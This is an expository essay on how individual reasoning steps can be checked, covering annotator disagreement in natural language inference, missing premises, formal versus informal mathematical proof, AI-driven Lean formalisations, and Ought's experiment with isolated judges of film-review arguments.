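Natural language inference (NLI), a task used in language processing research, closely resembles checking one step. A person reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The standard is looser than validity. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), the original aim was to model what a reasonable, attentive and informed person would plausibly infer.

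Most NLI research assumes that each pair has one correct label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski questioned this in 2019 after examining five popular datasets. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that these datasets had high overall agreement scores, but that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found people inherently disagreed about some of the examples. High average agreement is therefore weak evidence that people agree about any particular step.

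Workers also disagreed in the 2020 paper, which concerned sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a verb such as "reading" or "writing". The paper attributes this to each worker having pictured one scenario and found it hard to imagine another. It suggests that workers could reach a consensus by describing their scenarios to one another. This is plausible for steps with a missing detail, but the workers' checks would no longer be independent.

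*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* sorts the causes into ten categories, in three groups: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, unclear instructions, and the behaviour of the people labelling them. Several of the categories match the dependencies above. People differ over word meaning, for example whether "technological advances" include advances in electronics. They also differ over whether to count an implicature, such as the suggestion in "some students came" that not all of them did. The drug step would belong in another category, where the premise makes the hypothesis likely but not certain.

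Checkers can disagree about a step even when it is sound. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that some annotators in the VariErr dataset chose certain labels more often than others did, and that some pairs of annotators agreed more than other pairs. If three of five checkers reject a step, the writer can't tell from the vote alone whether the step is ambiguous or those three are strict. Asking each checker for a reason is more useful, because they may name the premise they found missing.

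AI models have also had trouble recognising ambiguity. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, built the first benchmark of whether models recognise the different readings of an ambiguous text, and found the task extremely hard for models at the time. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tested models on ambiguous sentences and adversarial variations of them. Most still struggled to identify the ambiguity, and some tended to answer yes whatever the question.

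But *Trick or Neat* also found that a simple classifier could reliably identify the ambiguous sentences using a model's internal activations. So the models contained this information even though their answers didn't reflect it. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so these results may not apply to current ones.

How developers train models to reason may matter here. Much recent progress comes from rewarding a model when a program confirms its answer, which suits mathematics and code. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared 60 experimental set-ups across three tasks and found that this type of reasoning made models worse at predicting how people's judgements would vary, while simple step-by-step reasoning improved the predictions of models trained on human feedback. One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for reaching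 a single right answer learns to look for one even when readers legitimately differ.

Researchers have fewer tools for testing defeasible reasoning than for testing mathematics, as *ArgGYM* (2026) points out. That benchmark generates its problems by program and verifies the answers automatically. *DERELAB* (2026) also generates its problems, and it tests for confirmation bias. Automatic verification is possible because of Phan Minh Dung's 1995 idea of representing a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Once the record is complete, a program can work out which arguments survive. For example, if B attacks A, C attacks B, and there are no other attacks, then A and C survive. The checker of a real report or court case has no complete record of attacks, so a good score on these problems wouldn't show whether a model can find the attacks itself.

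### A procedure for finding the missing premise

Readers fill gaps differently and often without noticing, so it helps to have them write down what they filled in. The procedure below has four parts and works better when whoever applies it can see the whole argument.

To find what a step leaves unsaid, a reader can start by keeping its sentence fixed and imagining different sentences elsewhere in the report. For each change, the reader asks whether it would alter their verdict on the step.

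| Imagined sentence elsewhere | Effect on the drug step | What the step left out |
|---|---|---|
| All the participants were adults. | Much weaker | Who took part |
| "Significant" here means statistically significant. | Weaker, if serious harms were rare | The sense of a word |
| The drug treats an otherwise fatal cancer. | Easier to accept | The standard for "safe" |
| The clinics lost half of the follow-up records. | Much weaker | That the records were reliable |
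| A second trial found liver damage in children. | Overturned | That no other evidence points the other way |
| The tablets are blue. | None | Nothing |

If adding a sentence changes the verdict, it points to something that should be among the declared inputs. Including a few sentences that should make no difference, such as one about the colour of the tablets, helps catch a checker who reacts to every addition.

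Next, ask what would make the premises true and the conclusion false. For the drug step, one answer is a serious harm too rare for the trial to detect. Suppose that the drug causes liver failure in one child in a thousand. The chance that none of the 300 children who took it would be affected is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

or about 74%. The trial would probably find nothing, and if a million children then took the drug, about a thousand of them would suffer liver failure.

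The next step is to write the missing premise, which should connect the trial's result to the drug's safety for children. Here, that premise is that anything that would make the drug unsafe for children would have shown up in this trial as a significant side effect. Together with the stated premise, this makes the step valid: if the drug were unsafe for children, the trial would have found a significant side effect, and it didn't. The premise "if the trial found no significant side effects, the drug is safe for children" would also make the step valid, but it is useless because it only repeats the step as a conditional, and any step can be made valid that way.

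Informal logicians often recommend charity here, which means choosing the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible. Charity helps a reader understand an author, but it is risky for a checker. In the Fermat run, a reviewer approved a false lemma after supplying a condition missing from the statement. A checker who supplies a missing premise should add it to the text and mark it as an addition, so that the author can confirm or reject it.

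Dan Levi objected in 1995 to the search for missing premises. According to *The Problem of Missing Premises*, he argued that the gaps appear only because analysts force arguments into a list of premises and a conclusion. If they instead used the context and the author's voice to interpret the argument, nothing would seem to be missing. Levi has a point, because the author may never have had the reconstructed premise in mind. But people who check steps separately don't have that context and voice, so somebody has to put what matters into words before dividing the work.

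The last step is to check that the missing premise is true as well as sufficient. The connecting premise above is sufficient, but the calculation about rare harms shows that it is probably false for a trial of this size. This check is easy to skip because finding a premise that completes the argument feels like a discovery.

The distinction also matters when a model writes the premises. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) used the model DeepSeek v3.2 to write one, two or three linking premises for each argument, which it labelled helpful. It also had the model write unhelpful premises, which left the claim unsupported or contradicted it. "Helpful" here means that the premises help the claim follow, so a helpful premise can still be false. If Reboul is right that readers trust what they have reconstructed themselves, the person who wrote a premise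 isn't the best judge of it either, and someone else should check it.

When the missing premise turns out to be false, the author can sometimes save the step by weakening the conclusion. If liver failure occurred in one child in a hundred or more during the trial period, the chance of seeing no case among 300 children would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a trial with no cases supports the claim that the drug causes liver failure in fewer than one child in a hundred over that period. This claim is much narrower than "safe for children", and it still depends on the 300 children resembling those who will take the drug and on the clinics being able to notice a case.

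## Whether the unsaid parts can always be written out

The author of the drug step could answer each of a checker's objections by adding a sentence about who took part, what "significant" means, or which medicine the drug is "safe" compared with. If this process always ended, a prose step would differ from a formal one only in how much its author had left out, and anyone willing to do the work could make any step checkable alone. Philosophers disagree about whether the process ends even in mathematics, the most favourable case.

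### Two accounts of a mathematician's proof

In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues contrast the formal definition of a proof, a sequence of deductions from axioms by fixed rules, with the practical definition, a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. Most published proofs meet only the practical definition, and the dispute is about how the two are connected.

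Many mathematicians think that a good proof can be routinely translated into a formal one, which philosophers call the standard view. Saunders Mac Lane wrote in 1986 that a proof is in practice a sketch, with enough detail for "a routine translation of this sketch into a formal proof". In his 1934 dissertation, he had already described about twenty routine moves, such as substituting a definition, and observed that a writer could shorten many proofs to a list of them. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, thought that translating a good proof would be "no more than an exercise of patience".

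In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) works out what such a translation would involve, using a textbook proof that √2 is irrational. If √2 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a² = 2b². So a² is even, and therefore a is even. Writing a = 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, and the fraction wasn't in lowest terms. A beginner may get stuck at "a² is even, and therefore a is even" and have to prove it. If a were odd, say 2k + 1, then a² would be 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd. The beginner can then use this result as a rule and accept the same step elsewhere immediately.

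On Hamami's account, a trained reader knows many such rules and breaks each step of a proof into pieces until every piece fits one of them. Each rule came from simpler ones, so a translator could unpack the rules until only basic logic and axioms remained, then write the result in a formal language.

John Robinson objected in 1997 that formalising a proof is often surprisingly hard and feels like a fresh mathematical problem. Hamami replies that "routine" here means mechanical, and that a mechanical procedure can be very hard to carry out. This is a good reply for the unpacking of learned rules, but a weaker one for the earlier stage, in which the reader searches for missing steps. Hamami requires only that the search use methods the field shares and take a reasonable time. By this standard, a proof with a gap that needs a new idea was never rigorous, even if many experts accepted it.

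Jody Azzouni proposed a looser connection, the derivation-indicator account, on which an informal proof indicates that a formal derivation exists but is not an abbreviation of one. In 2009 Azzouni dropped the phrase and wrote instead of packages of inference specific to each topic, which brought the account closer to its critics' views. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, asks how informal writing could reliably meet a standard defined in terms of formal derivations, when those are complex and fragile. Avigad answers that mathematicians have working practices that make this possible.

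The critics think that a formal version is a different object from the original proof. Yehuda Rav (1999) thought that a machine that could correctly decide any conjecture would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians get their methods and concepts from proofs, and a bare answer supplies neither. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Proof* (2026) goes further and argues that a proof can be valuable even if nobody could formalise it, and that being formalisable doesn't make it valuable. A defender of the standard view can accept much of this, since that view is only about when a proof is correct.

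Brendan Larvor's objections bear more directly on checking. He points out that mathematicians often rely on the content of what they are discussing, for example that a number greater than 1 which divides n can't also divide n + 1. Hamami answers that this is just a rule that applies only to whole numbers. Larvor also argues that translation changes an argument so much that "it is no longer the same piece of reasoning". Hamami compares the translation to compiling a computer program into machine code, where nobody expects the output to read like the original.

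Fenner Tanswell pointed out in 2015 that one informal proof has many formal counterparts, which aren't equivalent to one another. Without a way to select the right ones, an informal proof might correspond to both a correct formal proof and an incorrect one. Hamami answers that the right ones are those the routine translation produces, and that these are all correct if the reader was right to judge the original proof rigorous.

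DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, explain why it matters which formal proof one has. Suppose mathematicians trust a clumsy proof of a theorem and want to know whether an elegant new one works. A formal proof of the theorem wouldn't settle that, because they already had good reason to think one existed. They need a formal proof that tracks the elegant one, with a counterpart to each original step and the same dependencies between steps. DeDeo and Duede count Hamami among the philosophers who never explain this relation. That seems too harsh, because a translation that expands a proof one step at a time would track it, and would fail at a bad step. But people who formalise a theorem can take another route, and their success is then evidence for the theorem, not for the original argument.

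### Carroll's regress

One thing that can be missing from a step is an assumption. Early Greek proofs sometimes relied on assumptions nobody had stated, as Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) recounts. Euclid's first proposition, for example, uses the point where two circles cross, though none of his axioms guarantees that they cross. A later author can repair this by adding an axiom.

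Lewis Carroll used the same proposition in 1895 to show a gap that no added premise can fill. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but asks why Z must follow. Achilles therefore adds C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write C in his notebook, accepts it, and asks why Z must follow from A, B and C. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the exchange continues in the same way, with Achilles still writing months later.

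A kernel doesn't get stuck in this way because it has an application rule in its program. Suppose the list of assumptions contains a proof a of A, a proof b of B, and a proof c of A → (B → Z). The kernel accepts the term c a b, which applies c to a and the result to b, as a proof of Z. If the application rule were removed from the program, no term would prove Z from the same three assumptions. Adding Carroll's D as a fourth assumption wouldn't help, because using D also requires the application rule.

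So every formal step depends on a rule outside its premises. The program carries out the rule as an instruction, and Achilles's mistake was to keep writing it down as another statement for the Tortoise to consider. People can prove that a kernel's rules are sound, as Kumar and colleagues did for HOL Light, but that proof uses its own rules and couldn't persuade someone who refuses to follow any.

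Hamami notes that breaking a step into smaller ones has to end somewhere, and that for a human reader it ends when they recognise an instance of a rule they know. A mathematician who sees "a² is even, so a is even" accepts it without breaking it down further. A kernel's rules are few, public and the same for everyone, while a reader's rules depend on their education, and no reader could list them all. Two careful readers may therefore stop at different places, and a reader may follow a rule that is wrong.

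For about fifty years, mathematicians accepted a faulty proof of a theorem that Noel Baker published in 1970 on functions of complex numbers. According to Bayer and colleagues, the key step was that at least one of any two separate regions without holes must have a disconnected preimage (the set of points that the function sends into it). The function eᶻ + z is a counterexample to this step. Other authors relied on the theorem, and some adapted the faulty method for their own proofs. Nobody has repaired the proof along its original lines, and in early 2024 the theorem was an open question again. Hamami could correctly say that these readers misjudged the proof, but a reader who misapplies a rule can feel just as sure as one who applies it correctly.

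Larvor found a second regress, in the standard view. If an informal proof is only an argument that a formal proof exists, then the claim that the formal proof exists is also mathematical, rests on the same informal argument, and would need a formal proof in turn. Hamami avoids this by having the reader first judge the steps directly, using rules learned in training, and only then infer that a formal proof must exist.

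This answer depends heavily on the trained rules. *Rigor and formalization* (2024) objects that Hamami's version relies on controversial claims about knowledge and the mind. That version does make the psychological assumption that readers judge steps by matching them to stored patterns. Hamami accepts that evidence could refute this assumption, for instance by showing that mathematicians judge some proofs rigorous in another way. Ashton (2024) offers an alternative that bases rigour on conviction.

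### A three-line proof with its facts named

A writer can make a proof much easier to check without using a formal language. In a contribution to the article by Bayer and colleagues, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommends arranging a proof as a hierarchy instead of linear prose. Every step has a number and a current goal, and the writer names the assumptions and earlier results that the step uses. A step that is still too large gets its own numbered proof.

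Lamport's example of a hidden problem comes from a respected calculus textbook, where a proof begins by choosing two points in an interval, one smaller than the other. This is impossible if the interval has only one point. The proof is correct, but readers have to work out themselves why that case doesn't matter.

The following three-line proof that there is no largest prime comes from DeDeo and Duede, slightly reworded:

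Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be one more than the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime. But M is larger than N, which is a contradiction.

Written in Lamport's manner, with N! for the product, it becomes:

| Step | Statement | Facts it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N is prime, and no prime is larger than N | Assumption |
| 2 | M = N! + 1 | Definition |
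| 3 | No whole number from 2 to N divides M | Step 2; each of these numbers divides N!, so dividing M by it leaves remainder 1 |
| 4 | M is prime | Steps 4.1 to 4.4 |
| 4.1 | Suppose M is not prime | Assumption, for step 4 only |
| 4.2 | Some prime p divides M | Step 2, so M is at least 2; every whole number above 1 has a prime factor |
| 4.3 | p is at most N | Steps 1 and 4.2 |
| 4.4 | Contradiction | Steps 3, 4.2 and 4.3 |
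| 5 | M is larger than N | Step 2; N! is at least N |
| 6 | Contradiction | Steps 1, 4 and 5 |

DeDeo and Duede say the proof goes wrong at "so M is prime". They are right if that claim rests on step 3 alone. For N = 5, M is 121, which no number from 2 to 5 divides, but 121 = 11 × 11. If the claim also rests on step 1, it does follow, because any prime factor of M would have to be at most N. The correct verdict depends on which facts the author meant to use, and the prose version doesn't show which ones. Once the author names them, a checker can judge the step without guessing.

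The table also shows that no later step uses 4.1. Steps 4.2 to 4.4 already produce a contradiction from the original assumption, so the proof never needed to claim that M is prime. A formal proof would probably omit that claim. It would then prove the theorem without following the informal proof, so its acceptance wouldn't settle whether the informal proof was right.

The structured version is still far from formal. DeDeo and Duede print the opening of a Lean proof of the same theorem, which starts by proving that the product is at least 1 and uses this to show that M is at least 2. The table leaves that to the reader.

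### What large formalisations found

The largest test so far of whether the gaps in mathematicians' proofs can be filled is the theorem that lists the finite simple groups. Finite groups describe the symmetries of objects, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all the others. About 100 mathematicians proved the theorem in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote a complete Lean proof in 24 days.

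Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Another 34, about one for every 440 pages, were serious enough for Axiom to list as noteworthy deviations from the published record. The largest concerned a part of the proof called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a 1986 proof by Walter relied on the claim that certain operations never lead outside a given collection of groups. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to that claim. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a repair, which required a new theorem based on Solomon's work from 1976. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the result as an alternative route around the published argument.

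Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. The list of groups was right and the agents closed every gap, as one would expect on the standard view, since experts had studied the theorem for decades. Patient work can supply a missing hypothesis, but repairing the Unbalanced Group Theorem required mathematics that nobody had written down. The formal proof departs from the published one in 34 places, so it formalises a corrected version of the argument. Completed formalisations are also a selected sample, because a formalisation can be completed only if the theorem is true. Nobody could have completed a formalisation of Baker's argument as published, for example.

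Smaller projects show how much ordinary proofs leave unsaid. DeDeo and Duede compared a roughly 13,000-word proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture with its Lean version. The original has 17 labelled results, and the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Even if one also counts the original's numbered formulas and definitions, the Lean version has about nine declarations for each item. Having many small declarations can help a reader, because comparing them with a source is often easier than following the output of a tactic.

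Recent AI proofs sometimes reverse the usual order. Hindustan Times reports that Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out as Lean code with no traditional proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes subatomic forces, has a 1,147-page prose proof, but that the physicists who reviewed the result don't claim to understand it fully. They checked instead that the Lean version matched the problem. In such cases nobody has a sketch to translate, and the formal proof is the evidence. This comes close to Rav's machine. Efim Zelmanov, another contributor to the article by Bayer and colleagues, would probably keep thinking about a problem if a computer had approved a proof but he couldn't see the big ideas behind it. Avigad, who defends the standard view, made a related point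 in 2026 about an AI-completed formalisation of a theorem on packing spheres. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so the formalisation alone was "close to worthless", and the participants had mainly wanted to understand the result better.

### What filling the gaps costs

*Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) collects older estimates of the work needed to formalize proofs. In 2008 Thomas Hales estimated one week per textbook page, or $150 at an outsourced wage. In 2014 Avigad and John Harrison thought an expert could formalize between half a page and a page in a long day under ideal conditions. At Hales's rate, the 15,000 pages on simple groups would have taken one person nearly 290 years, or cost $2.25 million.

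The formal text is also much longer than the original. The third row of the table is the Stacks Project, a large online reference work on algebraic geometry. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta says Axiom's agents have translated it as well.

| Source | Pages | Lines of formal proof | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-order theorem (formalised by 2013) | 255 | over 150,000 | about 590 |
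| Classification of finite simple groups (2026) | about 15,000 | 43.1 million | about 2,900 |
| Stacks Project | about 7,654 | about 16 million | about 2,100 |

Line counts are a poor measure of effort, and these come from different systems and styles. The Fermat proof has about 100,000 lines for each of Wiles's 129 pages, mainly because it also had to prove the results those pages cite. Bernstein wrote computer-checked proofs for four papers in a few weeks each, although one of the proofs is nearly 10,000 lines long. Two other papers would have taken a few months each because the library lacked the background. Bernstein recommends that authors formalise their own proofs while writing the paper, since anyone else would have to reconstruct how the proof works. The same advice applies to prose, because often only the author knows which premise they meant.

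AI has made the work fast enough to do in bulk. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents translate 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean declarations, and they consider it economically feasible to do the same for the core of graduate mathematics. Their standard of success allows some gaps. If a textbook gives no proof of a result, the agents may assume it as an axiom, and a theorem still counts as done when a lemma it uses is unfinished. Lamport wrote in 2024 that routine machine-checked proofs were practical in only a few situations and didn't expect this to change for a couple of decades, but it changed in about two years.

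### Arguments without a closed list of premises

In the spring of 2026, Axiom's system found a gap in the proof of Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which says roughly that two people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that the proof rests on an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, an economist who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked colleagues about the gap, and they replied that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it. Experts had presumably been filling the gap themselves, which they don't need to do when the missing step is written out.

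To apply the theorem to two actual investors, someone has to establish that they started from the same beliefs, that each knows what the other thinks, that neither is lying, and that neither misread a number. This list has no obvious end. In mathematics, definitions limit what can matter. For example, an even number is twice a whole number, and no discovery will add an exception to that, as one could to a rule about the world.

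John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. For example, turning the key starts the car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe, or someone has stolen the engine. As with scientific laws, nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. This problem is different from Carroll's regress, and a program that applies rules doesn't solve it, because the premises are missing.

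In law, the problem arises even with rules that seem clear. H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, and Lon Fuller asked whether it would forbid putting up a working military truck there as a war memorial. The council could add exceptions for memorials and ambulances and still not have foreseen the next case. In ethics, W. D. Ross observed that a duty to help the victims of an accident can outweigh the duty to keep a promise to meet a friend. A utilitarian would answer that only the effect on people's welfare matters, which closes the list of relevant considerations but leaves the list of effects open. Jonathan Dancy argues that the same consideration can count for one act and against another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

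Defenders of writing everything out have several answers. One is to put all the exceptions into a single premise:

(the trial found no significant side effects) ∧ (nothing about the case is abnormal) → (the drug is safe for children)

Once this rule and its two conditions are declared as inputs, the step is deductive, and a kernel could check it. The later report of liver damage shows that the second condition was false, but the step remains valid. This helps because the author has marked where the rest of the evidence matters, and can ask one person to look for problems instead of hoping that every checker will. The search is still just as large, because that person may need to read the whole report and much else to confirm that nothing is abnormal.

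Another answer is to limit the conclusion to a stated body of evidence, for example "the documents in this file support the claim that the drug is safe". New evidence outside the file can't change whether that statement is true. But a parent wants to know whether the drug is safe, and someone still has to decide whether the file is complete. The world model in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues sets a similar limit, since a proof covers only the dangers that the model includes.

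Courts use procedure to close the list of exceptions. A party relying on an exception usually has to raise it and support it with evidence, often before a deadline. A court of appeal mostly works from the trial record. The judge can then check each step against a finite set of documents. A verdict that is correct on the record may still be wrong about what happened, so legal systems commonly let courts reopen some cases when new evidence appears.

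## Judging a natural-language step without the rest of the argument

In Ought's January 2020 experiment, the source of the high-school activists example, each judge saw only one step of an argument and a few short quotations, whereas a court of appeal can read the whole trial record. Ought wanted to know whether it could combine many judges' verdicts to tell true claims from false ones.

### Trees of claims about film reviews

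For each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim by writing subclaims that supported it and picking quotations that supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to rebut each step using only quotations.

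When a claim had three subclaims, judges assessed four steps, one from the subclaims to the claim and one from the quotations to each subclaim. Whoever judged the step to the claim had to assume that the subclaims were true and say how likely the claim was, from 0% to 100%. The other judges said how likely a subclaim was, given about 200 characters (a sentence or two) of quotations and the same amount of rebuttals.

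Ought called these depth-2 trees and also made two simpler versions. In the depth-1 version, the quotations supported the claim directly. In the depth-0 version, the judges saw only the claim and had to guess.

Several people rated each step with a percentage, and a chosen percentile of their ratings became the step's score. For example, if four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile gives a score of 17.5%. The step passed if its score was above a chosen threshold, and the tree passed only if every step did.

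Ought built 51 trees. The depth-2 results cover the 49 trees for which at least four people judged every step. These 49 trees contain 207 steps, and 24 of the trees had true claims while 25 had false ones. People made 2,722 judgements across the three versions, including 1,552 on depth-2 steps, or about 32 per tree.

### Ten true claims and one false one

With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. So 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true (91%), and 34 of the 49 verdicts were right (69%). Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it mattered less that the method rejected 14 true ones.

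The judges couldn't have relied on knowing the films, because those who saw only a claim gave true and false claims the same median probability, 50%. When they had to choose, they guessed right for 20 of the 51 trees.

If someone picked 11 of the 49 trees at random, at least 10 of them would have true claims less than once in 500 attempts. That comparison flatters the method, though, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Other settings did much worse:

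| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 55% |

The results depended so much on the settings because the judges disagreed widely about individual steps. They also tended to believe what they read, rating most steps above 50% on average even when the claim was false. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost exactly the lowest judgement, so under the best setting one low judgement out of about 32 could make a whole tree fail. This probably explains why so few false claims passed and so many true ones failed.

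The depth-1 trees did nearly as well as the depth-2 trees. At their best settings, the method accepted 9 true claims and 2 false ones, and 65% of the verdicts were right. Ought concludes that the experiment doesn't show a difference between the two depths. Judges of the top step in a depth-2 tree also saw more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The lack of a clear result matters for factored cognition, which needs deeper trees to let people judge material none of them could read in full.

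Ought lists other weaknesses: the expert who wrote each claim also wrote its tree, the experts were employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and many judges saw more than one step of a tree, although Ought excluded those who said this had influenced them. The experiment also had no group of judges who read the whole review, so it can't show how much better the same people would have done without isolation.

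The results for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, but those for depth 2 cover only 49. At the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, the percentages work out to 8 false claims accepted, but Ought's discussion of errors lists 9. The analysis of causes here uses those 9 trees.

### How a quotation misleads a careful judge

Ought describes what went wrong with the activists in two lines. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole review. Then

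P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who answers "60%" has read the quotation correctly, but the verdict on the claim is wrong because the review contained information the judge never saw. This is context loss, which can happen because the inference, like the one about the drug, is defeasible.

The second expert should have been able to prevent this by quoting the passage that cancels q, but often no such passage existed. Lowering a probability from 60% to 10% means dividing the odds by 13.5, from 1.5 to about 0.11. A review may do this through several small hints. Suppose it contains five independent ones, each 1.7 times as likely to appear if the activists are adults as if they are at school. Together they divide the odds by about 14, but one hint alone lowers 60% only to 47%, and two lower it to 34%. Ought found that a quotation of about 300 characters would sometimes have been enough,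 but in other cases the relevant remarks were spread over a review of some 5,000 characters.

Even when a claim is true, a short quotation from the text that supports it may give a judge little reason to believe it. For example, a critic may show that a film is good, or avant-garde, by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without ever saying so.

### Which errors isolation caused

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, and recorded every cause that contributed substantially to a wrong verdict, so a tree can appear in several rows.

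| Cause | Trees | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| **False claims accepted (9 trees)** | | |
| Judges overlooked that evidence was missing | 8 | Judging |
| A step was too complex | 8 | Size of the step |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Isolation |
| The claim wasn't clearly false | 3 | Building the tree |
| The rebuttals were badly chosen | 2 | Building the tree |
| **True claims rejected (12 trees)** | | |
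| The evidence was indirect | 6 | Isolation |
| It was unclear whether the claim was true | 5 | Building the tree |
| The tree gave no clear evidence | 3 | Building the tree |
| The claim was ambiguous or badly defined | 3 | Building the tree |
| The subclaims were too specific | 3 | Building the tree |

Overlooked gaps were among the most common causes of accepting a false claim. In one tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. They didn't establish what the reviewer was excited about, which was the film's artistic treatment of history.

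A judge could have noticed this gap without reading the review, because all the subclaims were on the screen. The second expert knew about the gap but couldn't point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and no sentence in the review states what the subclaims leave out. This was a judging error, made more likely by the rule about rebuttals. Judges with the full text would probably still make it if they didn't look for the gap.

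Ought lists the individual trees, so readers can see which causes occurred together. All three trees with ambiguous or figurative evidence also had a badly chosen rebuttal or a claim that wasn't clearly false. Five of the six true claims with indirect evidence also had a fault in how the tree was built. Isolation is therefore the only recorded cause for just 1 of the 21 wrong verdicts. It may still have been decisive in others, since someone who has read the review can often judge the claim correctly despite a badly built tree. But better claims and smaller steps would probably have removed a large share of the errors without giving anyone more to read.

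### Giving a model only the premises

Longer inputs can make an AI model perform worse, which is a reason to try hiding the rest of a film review or long proof from it, even though it can read the whole text in seconds. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance dropped by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although they could retrieve all the relevant information. It dropped even when the added text was blank space.

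*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) tests whether models judge a step better when they see less of the argument. It defines the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which someone can verify it. A model first picked out these premises, then judged whether the step was consistent with them. For comparison, the same model judged the step with the question and all the earlier steps in view. The table gives the percentage of steps that two of the models classified correctly, on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

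| Model and problems | All solutions: earlier steps | All solutions: premises only | Correct solutions: earlier steps | Correct solutions: premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 68.5 | 79.8 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 66.5 | 76.5 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 58.6 | 64.5 | 91.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 60.2 | 54.9 | 90.6 | 51.0 |

When the models were given only the premises, they found more errors but usually also rejected more correct steps. On the competition problems, the small Llama model rejected so many correct steps that it did worse overall.

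Much of the improvement came from recording which step depends on which, as the dependency graph does for lemmas in a formal proof, rather than from reading less. Mukherjee and colleagues classify a step as an accumulation error if it follows from its premises but one of those premises is wrong. In flawed solutions to the school problems, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors when it read all the earlier steps. The premise method recognised 45%, because a program followed the links between steps and applied the label automatically. For steps that contained a new mistake, the gain was smaller, from 48% to 55%.

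*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites a proof as modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and proof. The model then checks each module, seeing only that module and the statements it relies on. In a final call, the model reviews the reported errors and decides which are real.

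One of their examples shows why writing out the premises helps. A solution to an Olympiad problem proved that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the condition but contains both a positive and a negative number. The checker noticed the difference when the earlier result was written directly beside the lemma.

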